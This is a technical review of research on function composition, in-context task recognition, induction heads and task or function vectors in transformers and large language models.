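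If the model writes only the final answer, the framework treats the whole task as one step, with a separate choice for every task. The model then has nothing to reuse between tasks, so it would have to see nearly all of them. In strings of ten bits with two secret positions, transformers without written-out steps did only slightly better than guessing on unseen tasks, no matter how many other tasks they trained on. However, the framework describes what appears in the training data, and a network could still break the task into steps internally, as the one in Theorem C.2 does.

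### How many layers are necessary?

Ramesh and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that a transformer whose width is polynomial in the number of functions needs a number of layers proportional to L in the direct format, compared with a constant number in the step-by-step format (Conjecture C.3). Their Theorem C.2 shows that L layers are enough for the direct format.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that alternates between k mappings given in the prompt and k hidden mappings that the network has to store in its weights. When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the task. The first layer combines each hidden mapping with the prompt mapping that follows it, for all possible inputs at once. Each later layer joins two neighbouring stretches of these combined mappings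 into one twice as long. With k = 16, the stretches grow from 1 combined mapping to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, so five layers are enough.

The same doubling should work for functions that task tokens name. An early layer would expand each name into its full table, the next few layers would merge the tables of neighbouring slots, and a last layer would look up the data token in the merged table. For W, S, W, the network would first merge W and S into a mapping that sends a to b, b to a and c to itself. Merging that with the second W gives a mapping that sends a to c, b to a and c to b, which is correct for the whole chain. With ten data tokens, one merge takes about 1,000 hidden units, however many functions there are. A chain of 64 functions would need about eight layers instead of 64. A chain of five would need five layers either way, because merging takes one layer to expand the names, three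 to merge the tables and one to look up the data token.

This scheme divides the work differently from the one Ramesh and colleagues propose. Feed-forward layers would combine functions before the model uses the data token, and attention would carry whole tables instead of names. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to the design with task tokens, because their network has no feed-forward layers and its attention isn't causal (each position can also read later ones).

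### When the prompt contains the tables

Other theorems seem to contradict Theorem C.1 because they state that one-layer transformers can't compose functions. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can compose two functions only if its vector dimension, number of heads or feed-forward network size grows as a power of the input length. This proof holds even for unlimited precision, while an earlier one by Peng and colleagues assumed limited precision. Two layers are enough to solve the task.

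These theorems concern functions whose tables are in the prompt. An example from Wang and colleagues shows how this differs from using facts stored in the weights. If the prompt says "John plays football" and "The football game is on Sunday", the prompt alone is enough to work out which day John plays. If the first sentence is "John plays quarterback", the model also needs to know that quarterbacks play football, which has to come from its weights.

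A simplified case shows why tables in the prompt are hard for a single layer. Suppose the prompt lists a yes or no for each of n items, and another part of the prompt determines which item matters. The model answers from a blank token at the end, so its query is the same for every prompt. In each attention head, the output at that token is a fraction whose numerator and denominator each add one contribution from the list to one from the rest of the prompt. The head therefore has to compress the entire list into a few numbers in a way that doesn't depend on which item matters. The final feed-forward network has to recover any entry from this summary, for all 2ⁿ possible lists.

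Kozachinskiy and colleagues measure the difficulty by splitting the input into two parts and treating the first as a setting that selects a function of the second. Their measure, known in learning theory as the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of values for the second part on which different settings can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the example, different lists can produce every pattern on all n items, so the measure is at least n, and the size of a one-layer transformer has to grow with it.

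None of this applies to the task of Ramesh and colleagues in the step-by-step format. The prompt contains only names, its length doesn't depend on the size of the tables, and each pass applies only one function, which is stored in the weights. Wang and colleagues summarise a result by Chen and colleagues that, for any fixed number L, a transformer with L layers and causal attention can't efficiently compose L functions. That bound would be relevant to a model that has to trace an ancestor through a family tree in its prompt, but it has little bearing on functions stored in the weights.

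### What training finds

Theorem C.2 guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that in the direct format, gradient descent instead finds weights that memorise the training compositions.

Wang and colleagues prove a more precise version of this gap for their own task. They consider learners that obtain only averages over the data, and only to a certain precision, which is a common simplified model of gradient descent. If all training examples have the full length k, such a learner needs an amount of data or computing time that grows exponentially with k. A learner with unlimited time could determine the hidden mappings from a number of examples roughly proportional to k. The restricted learner needs far more because the mappings from the prompt are random and lie between the hidden ones, so a network that has learned only some of the hidden mappings gives the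 right answer hardly more often than chance. Training then provides almost no signal about which parts of the network are already right.

Shorter chains supply that signal. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the task with an amount of data polynomial in k if the training set includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on. Training can begin with the short chains or mix all lengths from the start. Even with mixed lengths, the layers learn in order, because a layer gets no useful gradient until the previous layer's output carries information. The proof fixes the value matrices in advance and uses very few but large training steps. In the team's experiments, a standard transformer with feed-forward layers learned chains of length 4 from a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when all its training examples had length 4.

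Written-out steps help in the same way, because the network gets a separate error signal for each function it applies. It can therefore learn S from any step that uses S, regardless of the rest of the chain.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the failures in the direct format. A random set of 2,000 in-order compositions includes about 13 of the 21 chains with at most one function, and about 100 of the 160 chains with two. Perhaps the share of short chains was too small, since chains with at most one function make up less than 1% of such a set. Training with a larger share of short chains would test this. The failure on pairs of bijections is harder to explain, because a bound that grows exponentially with chain length is weak at a length of two.

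Another set of experiments suggests that how training starts also matters. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on the earlier anchor tasks, in which certain tokens specify operations on a number. The anchors a, b, c and d mean "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8". Each prompt is a number followed by two anchors, and the model gives only the final result. For example, the answer to "23, a, b" is 29. The team trained on 14 of the 16 pairs of anchors and held out (c, d) and (d, c).

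They varied two settings. One was the size of the random weights at the start of training. They drew the weights of each matrix from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. With 100 inputs, γ = 0.2 gives 0.40, γ = 0.5 gives 0.10 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.025. The other setting was weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The results fell into three groups:

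- With large initial weights, the network mostly memorised its training examples and did poorly on new numbers, even with familiar pairs of anchors.
- With weights of intermediate size, it handled new numbers for the 14 familiar pairs but failed on the two unseen ones.
- With small initial weights, and especially with strong weight decay, it also handled the unseen pairs.

Some networks in the middle group usually gave the same answer for c, d as for d, c, although that answer was wrong. These networks had learned that the order of the anchors doesn't matter, but not what each anchor does.

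To test whether the networks worked in steps, Zhang and colleagues blocked the information from the second anchor in a two-layer model and compared the outputs. In the networks that generalised, inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 with "add 5" and 27 with "add 1" (both 28), led to similar outputs. In the networks that failed on unseen pairs, these outputs had little in common. This is good evidence that the networks that generalised compute a shared intermediate result, even though they never have to write it out.

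The team suggests that small initial weights and weight decay favour simpler solutions, and that four reusable operations are simpler than 14 separate ones. Consistent with this, the first-layer query weights pointed in only a few directions in the networks that generalised, but in many directions in those that memorised. The same settings also improved accuracy on SCAN and COGS, two standard tests of composition in language. On COGS, networks with either kind of setting could exceed 99% accuracy on familiar types of combination and still differ widely on new ones.

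These results show that ordinary training can teach a transformer to answer a new combination of two operations directly, so the failure on pairs of bijections needn't be a fixed limit of transformers. But the anchors are an easier case because all four add or subtract a number, so a network can apply an unseen pair by adding the two amounts and then adding the total to the input. Random bijections have no such common form, and a network that composes them has to use a consistent code for an intermediate token that it is never shown. Smaller initial weights might still help with bijections, but the experiments with anchors can't show whether they do.

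## What happens when the task is shown by examples, and when it is new?

If a prompt names its task, an attention head only has to find the task token and copy it. But when the prompt shows the task by examples, no single position identifies the task, so the network has to combine evidence from many positions. It can then either recognise a task already stored in its weights or estimate the rule from the examples alone. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on a problem that allows both approaches and traced the circuits responsible.

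### Four ways to continue a sequence

The problem uses Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The mapping S from the running example becomes a chain if each letter is followed by its image under S with probability 0.8 and by each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. The most likely letter after a, with probability 0.8, is then b in the chain for S and another a in the same kind of chain for W. A chain's transition matrix is the table of all its next-state probabilities.

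Gibson and colleagues drew K random transition matrices over ten states before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence had up to 256 states generated from one of these matrices, and the network had to predict every next state without a label for the matrix. They tested generalisation on newly drawn matrices. The network had two layers, each with one attention head and 256 hidden units, and its vectors had length 64.

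Park and colleagues had already found in 2024 that such networks move between four strategies during training. The strategies differ in whether they rely on stored chains ("Mem") or not ("Gen"), and in whether they use the frequencies of single states (1) or of neighbouring pairs (2). Suppose the only training chains are those for S and W, and the prompt is a b c a, from the S chain:

| Strategy | What it takes from the prompt | What it takes from the weights | Probability of b next |
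|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | No particular chain | 0.29 |
| 2-Gen | How often each state followed the current one | No particular chain | 0.50 |
| 1-Mem | Which stored chain fits the state frequencies | The stored transition matrices | 0.45 |
| 2-Mem | Which stored chain fits the pairs | The stored transition matrices | 0.79 |

The true probability is 0.8. Both chains visit all three letters equally often, so 1-Mem gives them equal weight and predicts the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45. The pairs ab, bc and ca have a joint probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 under S and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 under W. S is therefore 64 times as likely, and 2-Mem comes close to the true value after four letters. The two generalising strategies add 1 to every count, which gives the Bayesian estimate if all probabilities are equally plausible at the start. Since b has followed a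 once, 2-Gen estimates (1 + 1)/(1 + 3) = 0.5 and needs a longer prompt to get closer to 0.8.

### The task recognition head

Networks that train on few chains end up with 2-Mem. To find the circuit behind it, Gibson and colleagues took each connection between two parts of the network, replaced what passes along it with an average over many sequences, and measured how far the prediction changed. The circuit has four steps:

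1. In the first attention layer, every position attends to the one before it, so it now holds a pair of neighbouring states.
2. The first feed-forward layer encodes the pair (s_{i−1}, s_i) as a vector λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).
3. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors.
4. The second feed-forward layer decodes the average, together with the current state, into probabilities for the next state.

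As formulas, steps 3 and 4 are

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

π_n = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

Gibson and colleagues call φ_n a task vector and the whole circuit a task recognition head, although the circuit includes both feed-forward layers. Step 4 resembles the lookup table in Theorem C.1, with φ_n in place of the task token and a list of probabilities in place of a single output. Selection works differently, however. Ramesh and colleagues hypothesize that attention selects the function, whereas in this circuit a feed-forward layer must first prepare the evidence for attention.

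That layer is necessary because the encoding λ has to be nonlinear. A linear encoding would add one term for each state in the pair, u(s_{i−1}) + v(s_i). Averaged over a long sequence, this sum depends only on how often each state occurs, so the chains for S and W would produce the same task vector. A hidden unit that responds only to the pair ab is active at 27% of the positions in the S chain and 3% in the W chain, and this difference remains after averaging.

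The best evidence for the circuit comes from patching. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain, A, and replaced the second attention layer's output with its output on a sequence from another chain, B. The network then applied B's transition matrix to the current state from A's sequence. Only the second feed-forward layer and the final matrix come after the second attention layer. The final matrix can't combine a task with a state, for the same reason that a sum couldn't give the right answers for S and W, so the feed-forward layer must do the lookup.

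The team also measured the mutual information between the task vector and the chain, which is how many bits of information the vector contains about which chain produced the sequence. For K chains it can't exceed log₂ K bits, or 6 bits for 64 chains, and it rose towards that limit during training. Results from linear decoders suggested that the vector encodes the probability of each stored chain rather than the frequencies of the pairs.

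### Estimating the rule from the prompt

With many training chains, the network instead builds an induction head, a strategy called 2-Gen. The current state has usually occurred many times before, and the head attends simultaneously to all the states that followed those occurrences. If a has occurred ten times and b followed it eight times, the network gives b a probability of 80%. This strategy works for any chain because the weights contain only the matching procedure.

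The disadvantage of estimating a chain from the sequence is that this takes more evidence than recognising a stored one. With ten states, each state occurs about 26 times in a full sequence, and the network has to estimate that state's ten transition probabilities from those 26 cases. Recognising one of 64 stored chains takes only 6 bits of information.

The induction head forms abruptly in training. Its two parts, attention to the previous position and matching, are of little use without each other. To study how training gets started, Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to eight parameters, plus the positional preferences of each layer. They found that each part helps slightly on its own. For example, a random ten-state chain returns to the same state after two steps with probability 0.108 on average, slightly more than one in ten. Attention to the previous state therefore improves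 the prediction a little even before the second layer can use it properly. Because of these small benefits, training strengthens both parts until the error suddenly drops.

The researchers tested this by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the two-step correlation. As the theory predicted, attention to the previous position then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

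### A race between two circuits

Which circuit the network builds first depends on whether K is above or below a threshold of about 94 chains. Below the threshold, the network starts to memorise and never forms an induction head, while above it the induction head forms first. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks at the threshold that differed only in their random starting weights. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

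They explain the threshold as a race between two circuits, modelling the prediction as the blend ϑπ_a + (1 − ϑ)π_b. Training raises ϑ whenever circuit a predicts better. The learning signal for circuit a is scaled by ϑ and that for circuit b by 1 − ϑ, so at ϑ = 0.9 circuit b receives only a tenth of its full signal. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would predict better in the end. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time for any K above the threshold.

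If this is right, changing the speed of either circuit should move the threshold. The team tried both:

- They slowed the induction head by scaling down the gradient on attention to the previous position. The threshold roughly doubled.
- They sped up memorisation by giving the second feed-forward layer the true identity of the chain. The threshold rose about tenfold.

Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test because it changes neither the architecture nor the task. Supplying the chain's identity changes the task as well as the speed, because the network no longer has to recognise the chain.

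### Generalisation that fades

An induction head that forms first may not last. A network trained on a few hundred or a few thousand chains learns to predict new chains, but with further training it loses that ability and memorises the training chains, because memorising them gives a lower training error.

Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes, from the appearance of the induction head until the training error falls below the lowest error 2-Gen could achieve. The time grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², and the best fit put K₂ at about 7,000 chains. Under this formula, the takeover takes four times as long when the distance to K₂ is halved, and it never happens beyond K₂, though no finite training run can confirm that it never would. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains the networks had memorised put the limit at about 5,000.

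This threshold seems to come from limited capacity. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, about seven times the number of weights in the network, judging by its matrix sizes. To find out which part limits capacity, the team built a simplified network with only the recognition circuit, which receives the pairs directly, averages their encodings and decodes the result. Adding a second hidden layer to the encoder barely changed the number of chains at which memorisation stopped helping, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers reduced it by a factor of ten. This number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. The bottleneck is therefore mainly in turning a task vector into the right probabilities, which is the step where the functions are stored according to the lookup account.

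Surprisingly, the same stripped-down network predicted new chains about as well as 2-Gen when the task vector had a length of 100 or more and there were very many training chains, even though it has no induction head. With ten states there are 100 possible pairs, so a vector of that length can hold the frequency of every pair, and the decoder can use the frequencies for the current state. With few training chains, the network still memorised them at the same vector length.

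Gibson and colleagues found the same result in the full transformer. They forced the second attention layer to attend evenly, which rules out an induction head, and made the vectors about 100 long. All four strategies still appeared. Success on new tasks therefore doesn't prove that a model has an induction head, and the same circuit can either retrieve stored tasks or estimate new ones, depending on its training.

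### Recognising a task over several layers

The recognition head gathers all its evidence in one average. A deeper network could use the result of an early average to decide what to collect next. Raj and Reddy (2026) asked when that helps in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* They used linear regression, where the prompt contains pairs x and y, with y = θ · x plus noise, and the vector θ is the task. For a fair comparison, they gave shallow and deep networks the same total number of averages to share between positions.

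If the values of θ follow a Gaussian distribution, depth doesn't help. The uncertainty left after measuring θ then doesn't depend on the result, so there is no benefit in waiting for that result before choosing the next measurement.

Raj and Reddy then arranged 256 tasks as the leaves of a binary tree with eight levels of branching. Each of the 255 branching points has its own coordinate in θ, and only the eight on the path to the correct leaf are non-zero. A deep network can measure the coordinate at the root, whose sign shows which half of the tree holds the task, and then measure the next one in that half. A one-layer network has to fix all its measurements in advance. It can measure a whole level of the tree at once, but this weakens the signal relative to the noise. By their calculation, noise limits this approach to about 2.8 levels, whereas the step-by-step search resolves about 5.6.

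Trained networks behaved largely as predicted. Deep and shallow networks did equally well on Gaussian tasks. On the tree, the deep network beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could find, but it was less accurate than the step-by-step search.

In these networks, the feed-forward layers set the attention keys and so determine what attention collects. When Raj and Reddy replaced the keys with those from a run on a different task, the error rose most if the two tasks separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. They had designed the architecture so that feed-forward layers could set the keys, but a more conventional linear attention network gave the same result. So feed-forward layers can help select a task as well as carry it out, at least when recognising the task takes several rounds.

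### A mixture of known tasks

A prompt can be new without its task being new, and a new task can be anything from a variation on a stored one to a rule of another form. The mildest variation is a blend of stored tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe how networks represent such blends. They trained transformers on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression and on Markov chains with six states. In the simplest version there are three tasks. The task vector θ_k is the average residual stream in long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. In the middle layers, the residual stream at position t is close to

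μ_t + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν

where μ_t is the average at that position, ν depends only on the current token, and the weights β_k are positive or zero and add up to 1. The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle, and the weights give a point inside it. As a sequence gets longer, the point moves from the middle towards the corner of the right task. Along the way, the weights closely follow the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the three tasks.

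Yan and colleagues then moved the point by hand to random places in the triangle. For the Markov chains, the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the network's prediction and the matching blend fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they attached the wrong tasks to the corners, the distance stayed between 0.14 and 0.20.

The formula adds the task and the current token, as the sum a + W did in the construction of Ramesh and colleagues. A lookup should turn this sum into something that depends on the combination of task and token. The measurements for the Markov chains fit this: of the variation that task and token explain, their interaction accounted for less than 0.1% in the first of six layers, 12.5% in the fourth and 51% in the last. For the dice, where the next roll doesn't depend on the current one and there is nothing to look up, the interaction never exceeded 1.3%. However, these measurements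 can't distinguish the effect of the attention layers from that of the feed-forward layers.

A network that can represent a blend of stored tasks may still fail to recognise a new task that is such a blend. Suppose it stores two coins, which land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.2, and the prompt shows tosses of a new coin with probability 0.55, halfway between them. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, Bayes' rule makes the 0.2 coin about 50,000 times as likely as the 0.9 coin. A network that only retrieves stored tasks would therefore predict heads with probability 0.2, although counting the heads gives 0.55. Such a network blends tasks only while it is uncertain which one applies, and that uncertainty disappears as examples accumulate, even if none of the stored tasks is right.

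### Outside the triangle

The networks of Yan and colleagues used other directions in the residual stream to handle tasks outside their training set. The researchers trained them on three major tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a growing number of minor tasks, which shared the remaining 10%. On sequences from new tasks, the residual stream stayed partly within the plane of the triangle when there were few minor tasks, but became almost perpendicular to it as their number grew, and predictions came to depend on statistics of the prompt, such as counts of pairs.

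As with the embeddings in the networks of Ramesh and colleagues, a nearly right angle is weak evidence on its own, so Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the residual stream. The table gives the damage as a share of what the network gains from its context, so 100% means that the examples no longer helped:

| Training data | Task-vector plane removed: major tasks | Task-vector plane removed: new tasks | Other directions removed: major tasks | Other directions removed: new tasks |
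|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions reduced performance by 3% or less. Retrieval and estimation can thus coexist in one network and depend on largely separate directions. This result holds in the middle layers but not in the last ones. It also requires that the next token be predictable from the task's identity and a few recent tokens. The residual stream had no such structure in a test with long nested brackets, where that information is not enough.

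Yan and colleagues disagree with Gibson and colleagues about what drives the change from retrieval to estimation. In their networks, the change disappeared when they added tasks while keeping the amount of data per minor task constant. Making the vectors 16 times as long only delayed it. They conclude that the change depends on the data per task and not on the size of the network. The two findings are compatible if they concern different thresholds. With more tasks in the same amount of data, each task appears less often and the network memorises it more slowly, which is how Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold at 94. The capacity limit near 7,000 may lie beyond the range Yan and colleagues could test.

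### A new rule from a familiar family

A new Markov chain has the same form as the training chains but different probabilities. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study of tasks that are new in this way. Its tasks are the functions z = ax + by modulo 29, one for each of the 29² = 841 pairs (a, b). The prompt gives up to 32 examples of x, y and z but does not state a or b.

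A six-layer network began to solve unseen tasks when its training set included about 256 of the 841 tasks. With 256, this ability rose during training and then faded, as it later did in the experiments on Markov chains. A four-layer network kept the ability to the end of training, while a two-layer network needed 512 tasks to have it at the end. When the six-layer network became able to solve unseen tasks, its accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that it had switched methods.

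He and colleagues propose that the networks rescale and combine the examples without ever working out a and b. Suppose the hidden rule is a = 2, b = 3, the prompt contains (1, 2) → 8 and (2, 1) → 7, and the question is (4, 5). Twice the first example's input plus the second's gives (4, 5), so the answer is 2 × 8 + 7 = 23. The first example alone is enough only for its own multiples, such as (3, 6) → 24. As this account predicts, networks given one example were right only on its multiples. With more examples, the four-layer network also solved many questions that require combining them, while the two-layer network often failed on these.

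The team also found attention heads that represent the numbers on circles, ordered by their discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition of angles. However, training succeeded only when every batch contained all training tasks equally often, and the network learned nothing from random batches. The threshold of 256 is therefore specific to this training scheme.

### New combinations of known functions

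Combining stored functions is harder for a network than choosing new coefficients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained GPT-2-style networks to continue a curve from up to 40 of its points. The basic curves were multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. In addition to these, one network trained on multiples of sin 3x and another on sums of a sin x curve and a sin 2x curve. Both saw the same number of examples.

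Given more than 30 points, both networks fitted the basic curves almost perfectly. On sums of all four curves, the network trained without sums had a mean squared error of 0.184, about half that of random guessing. The other network, whose training included only one type of sum, had an error of 0.0007.

A possible explanation is that training on single curves rewards retrieval, because the network can identify which of the curves it was given and estimate one multiplier. Once training includes a sum, the network has to estimate two multipliers at the same time, and a procedure for that extends easily to four. This is conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues didn't look inside the networks. The explanation would resemble the result of Ramesh and colleagues, whose networks needed a few longer compositions in addition to the 21 chains with at most one function.

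Products were harder than sums. The error on sin x times cos 2x, which none of the networks had trained on, was 0.023 when training included no products, 0.008 when it included one type and 0.002 when it included four. Compositions such as sin(cos x), in which one function changes the input of the next, were harder still. A Llama 3 model, pretrained on a vast amount of text and then fine-tuned on the basic functions, also failed on compositions unless the fine-tuning data included some.

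### Tasks and instructions without support in training

Some theorists describe all in-context learning as Bayesian recognition of a stored task. On that account, a task that never occurred in training has a prior probability of zero, and no number of examples can raise it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, accept this for direct answers and look for a way round it. If the new task is a chain of K familiar steps, the model can recognise and carry out each step in turn. With N examples, the error of the whole chain is at most

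Σ_k (β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k)

where α_k measures how well each example distinguishes step k from other tasks, β_k covers the difficulties that don't depend on N, and ε_k is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. The errors add up, so one badly learned step can ruin the chain.

The zero-prior argument holds for a predictor that only retrieves, but not for transformers in general. In the experiments on Markov chains, a new chain also had zero probability under the training data, yet networks with an induction head could predict it because it had the same form as the old ones. The same circuit would fail if the next state depended on the last two, because it counts only what followed the current state.

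Tong and colleagues also consider familiar tasks with an unfamiliar or misleading instruction. Suppose the instruction makes a wrong task 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and each example makes the right task 4 times as likely. Five examples are then enough to outweigh the instruction, because 4⁵ = 1,024. If every example comes with its own misleading instruction, the support for the wrong task also grows with each example. When each instruction favors the wrong task by a factor of 3, more examples still make the right task more likely, though slowly. When the factor is 5, they make it less likely. For instructions never paired with the task in training, the theorem needs an added assumption about how the model's scores extend to them, because the training data alone don't determine this.

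The team tested the idea by giving Qwen3-235B, a large language model, up to 50 worked additions in which another symbol replaced the plus sign. When the symbol was always ×, the model's probabilities for the correct digits settled as examples accumulated, but when it varied between ×, / and −, they kept jumping. In another task, which assigns a sport to each country, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 0.559 with eight examples that pointed to a single rule and 0.164 with eight that fitted several.

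The experiment on composed tasks is less convincing. Tong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on six-digit addition, then had it add seven-digit numbers by following a plan. A plan made of operations the model had practised gave steadier results than one that included seven-digit additions. The second plan did worse than having the model answer directly. But the model had received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the successful plan and none for the seven-digit additions, so the comparison mostly confirms that a model is better at steps it has practised. The researchers supplied the plan in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could work out how to break down a new task by itself.

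## Do large language models use the same division of work?

Ramesh and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that always name each function with its own token. Large language models learn from ordinary text, where a task can appear as an instruction, a few examples or an unfinished sentence. Nothing in that training requires a model to represent the task separately from the input. If a model does so anyway, researchers should be able to transfer the task's representation from one prompt to another and have the model perform that task on the new input.

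The most directly relevant experiments use open models from 2019 to 2024, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma 2, because researchers have to read and change the models' activations. Most of these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may work differently.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They proposed that the first L layers condense the examples into a vector at the last arrow and that the remaining layers apply this vector to "Corn". In a normal run, the arrow can attend to the examples and to "Corn" in every layer, so the two stages are hard to tell apart. The team separated them with two runs:

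1. They gave the model the examples with a dummy word, "Plum", in place of "Corn", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
2. They gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with the recorded vector.

The second run contains no examples, so the vector is the model's only source of information about the task. The vector can't contain the answer for "Corn" because "Corn" was absent from the first run.

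The team tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including capitals, translation, plurals and the next letter of the alphabet, using seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. With the vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither vector nor examples, they reached only 10% to 20%. On capitals, LLaMA 13B scored 86% with examples, 84% with the vector and 17% with neither. Some models lost more accuracy on translation. On English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B fell from 76% with examples to 26% with the vector.

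Patching worked best at a similar intermediate layer in all the models. Presumably, the model hasn't fully identified the task before that layer, and after it too few layers remain to apply the task to a new word.

In these runs, the model had no other source of information about the task, so Hendel and colleagues also put a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, LLaMA's answers followed the vector 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%. The patch erases what the arrow has gathered from the examples up to that layer. Later layers can still attend to the examples, but they mostly don't use them to identify the task again.

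A task vector of this kind is the entire residual stream at one position, so it mixes the output of attention and feed-forward layers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply the task information. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed a rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If this made the right answer more probable, the head had contributed information about the task.

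GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and the team kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs for a task is its function vector. The team added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model, and measured accuracy on six tasks such as antonyms, capitals and plurals:

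| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. When the prompt has no examples, the vector reproduces only part of that effect.

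The vector also works in sentences that look nothing like the prompts it came from. GPT-J completed sentences beginning 'The word "x" means' with an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. Even when the sentence called for a synonym, the vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%.

Later layers have to process a function vector before it yields an answer, so the vector does more than make certain answers more likely whatever the input. If one applies the final matrix directly to the capitals vector, the result does favour words like "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But when Todd and colleagues constructed a substitute vector with nearly the same readout over the whole vocabulary, it scored 29% on capitals, compared with 83% for the original. The original also lost most of its effect when they added it in the late layers, where a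 vector that simply favoured certain words should still work.

Like the task token S in the running example, a function vector identifies a function without containing its outputs, and attention brings it to the position where the model uses it. However, neither team traced how the later layers use the vector, so these experiments alone can't show that feed-forward layers look up the output.

### How the examples combine

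The examples in a prompt are spread over many positions, unlike a task token, which occupies one. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traces how the small model Gemma-2 2B collects the information from these examples. The paper uses five tasks on which the model is 88% to 100% accurate: copying, capitalisation, the past tense, countries and their capitals, and athletes and their sports.

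In the simplest possible circuit, the model processes each example separately. The position of "Paris" attends to "France" and so holds information about the pair. The last position in the prompt then attends to all the example answers and to the new question word. To test whether this circuit is sufficient, the team cut the other connections between positions by replacing the keys and values that pass along them with those from a prompt of random words.

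With the simple circuit alone, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. It also needed information to pass between the examples. The team restored connections between the question words of different examples, between their answers, or both, depending on the task. With ten examples in the prompt, this brought accuracy back to at least 90% of the full model's. Connections between neighbouring examples were usually enough, although capitalisation needed connections between more distant answers. The same circuits also recovered at least 90% of full accuracy in versions of Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion weights.

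The model passes information between examples in its lower half and collects it mostly in its middle and upper layers. The function-vector heads mainly do the collecting. As with the task recognition head in small transformers, the model must prepare the evidence before attention can gather it into one vector.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the last position receives from the examples. The model still answered correctly when they replaced this information with activations from other valid examples of the same task, but it mostly failed when the activations came from pairs that broke the relation, such as a country with an unrelated city. The connection from the examples to the last position therefore carries the task rather than the particular words, as expected if it takes the place of a task token.

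Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how the contributions of single examples combine. They mostly used Gemma-2 2B, with checks on other models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families. For each prompt, they added up the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last position to get a function vector v. They then let the last position attend only to example i and the new question word, which gave a vector v_i for that example. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

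v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

The average cosine between the two sides was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Adding the reconstructed vector to prompts without examples recovered most of the original vector's effect on accuracy.

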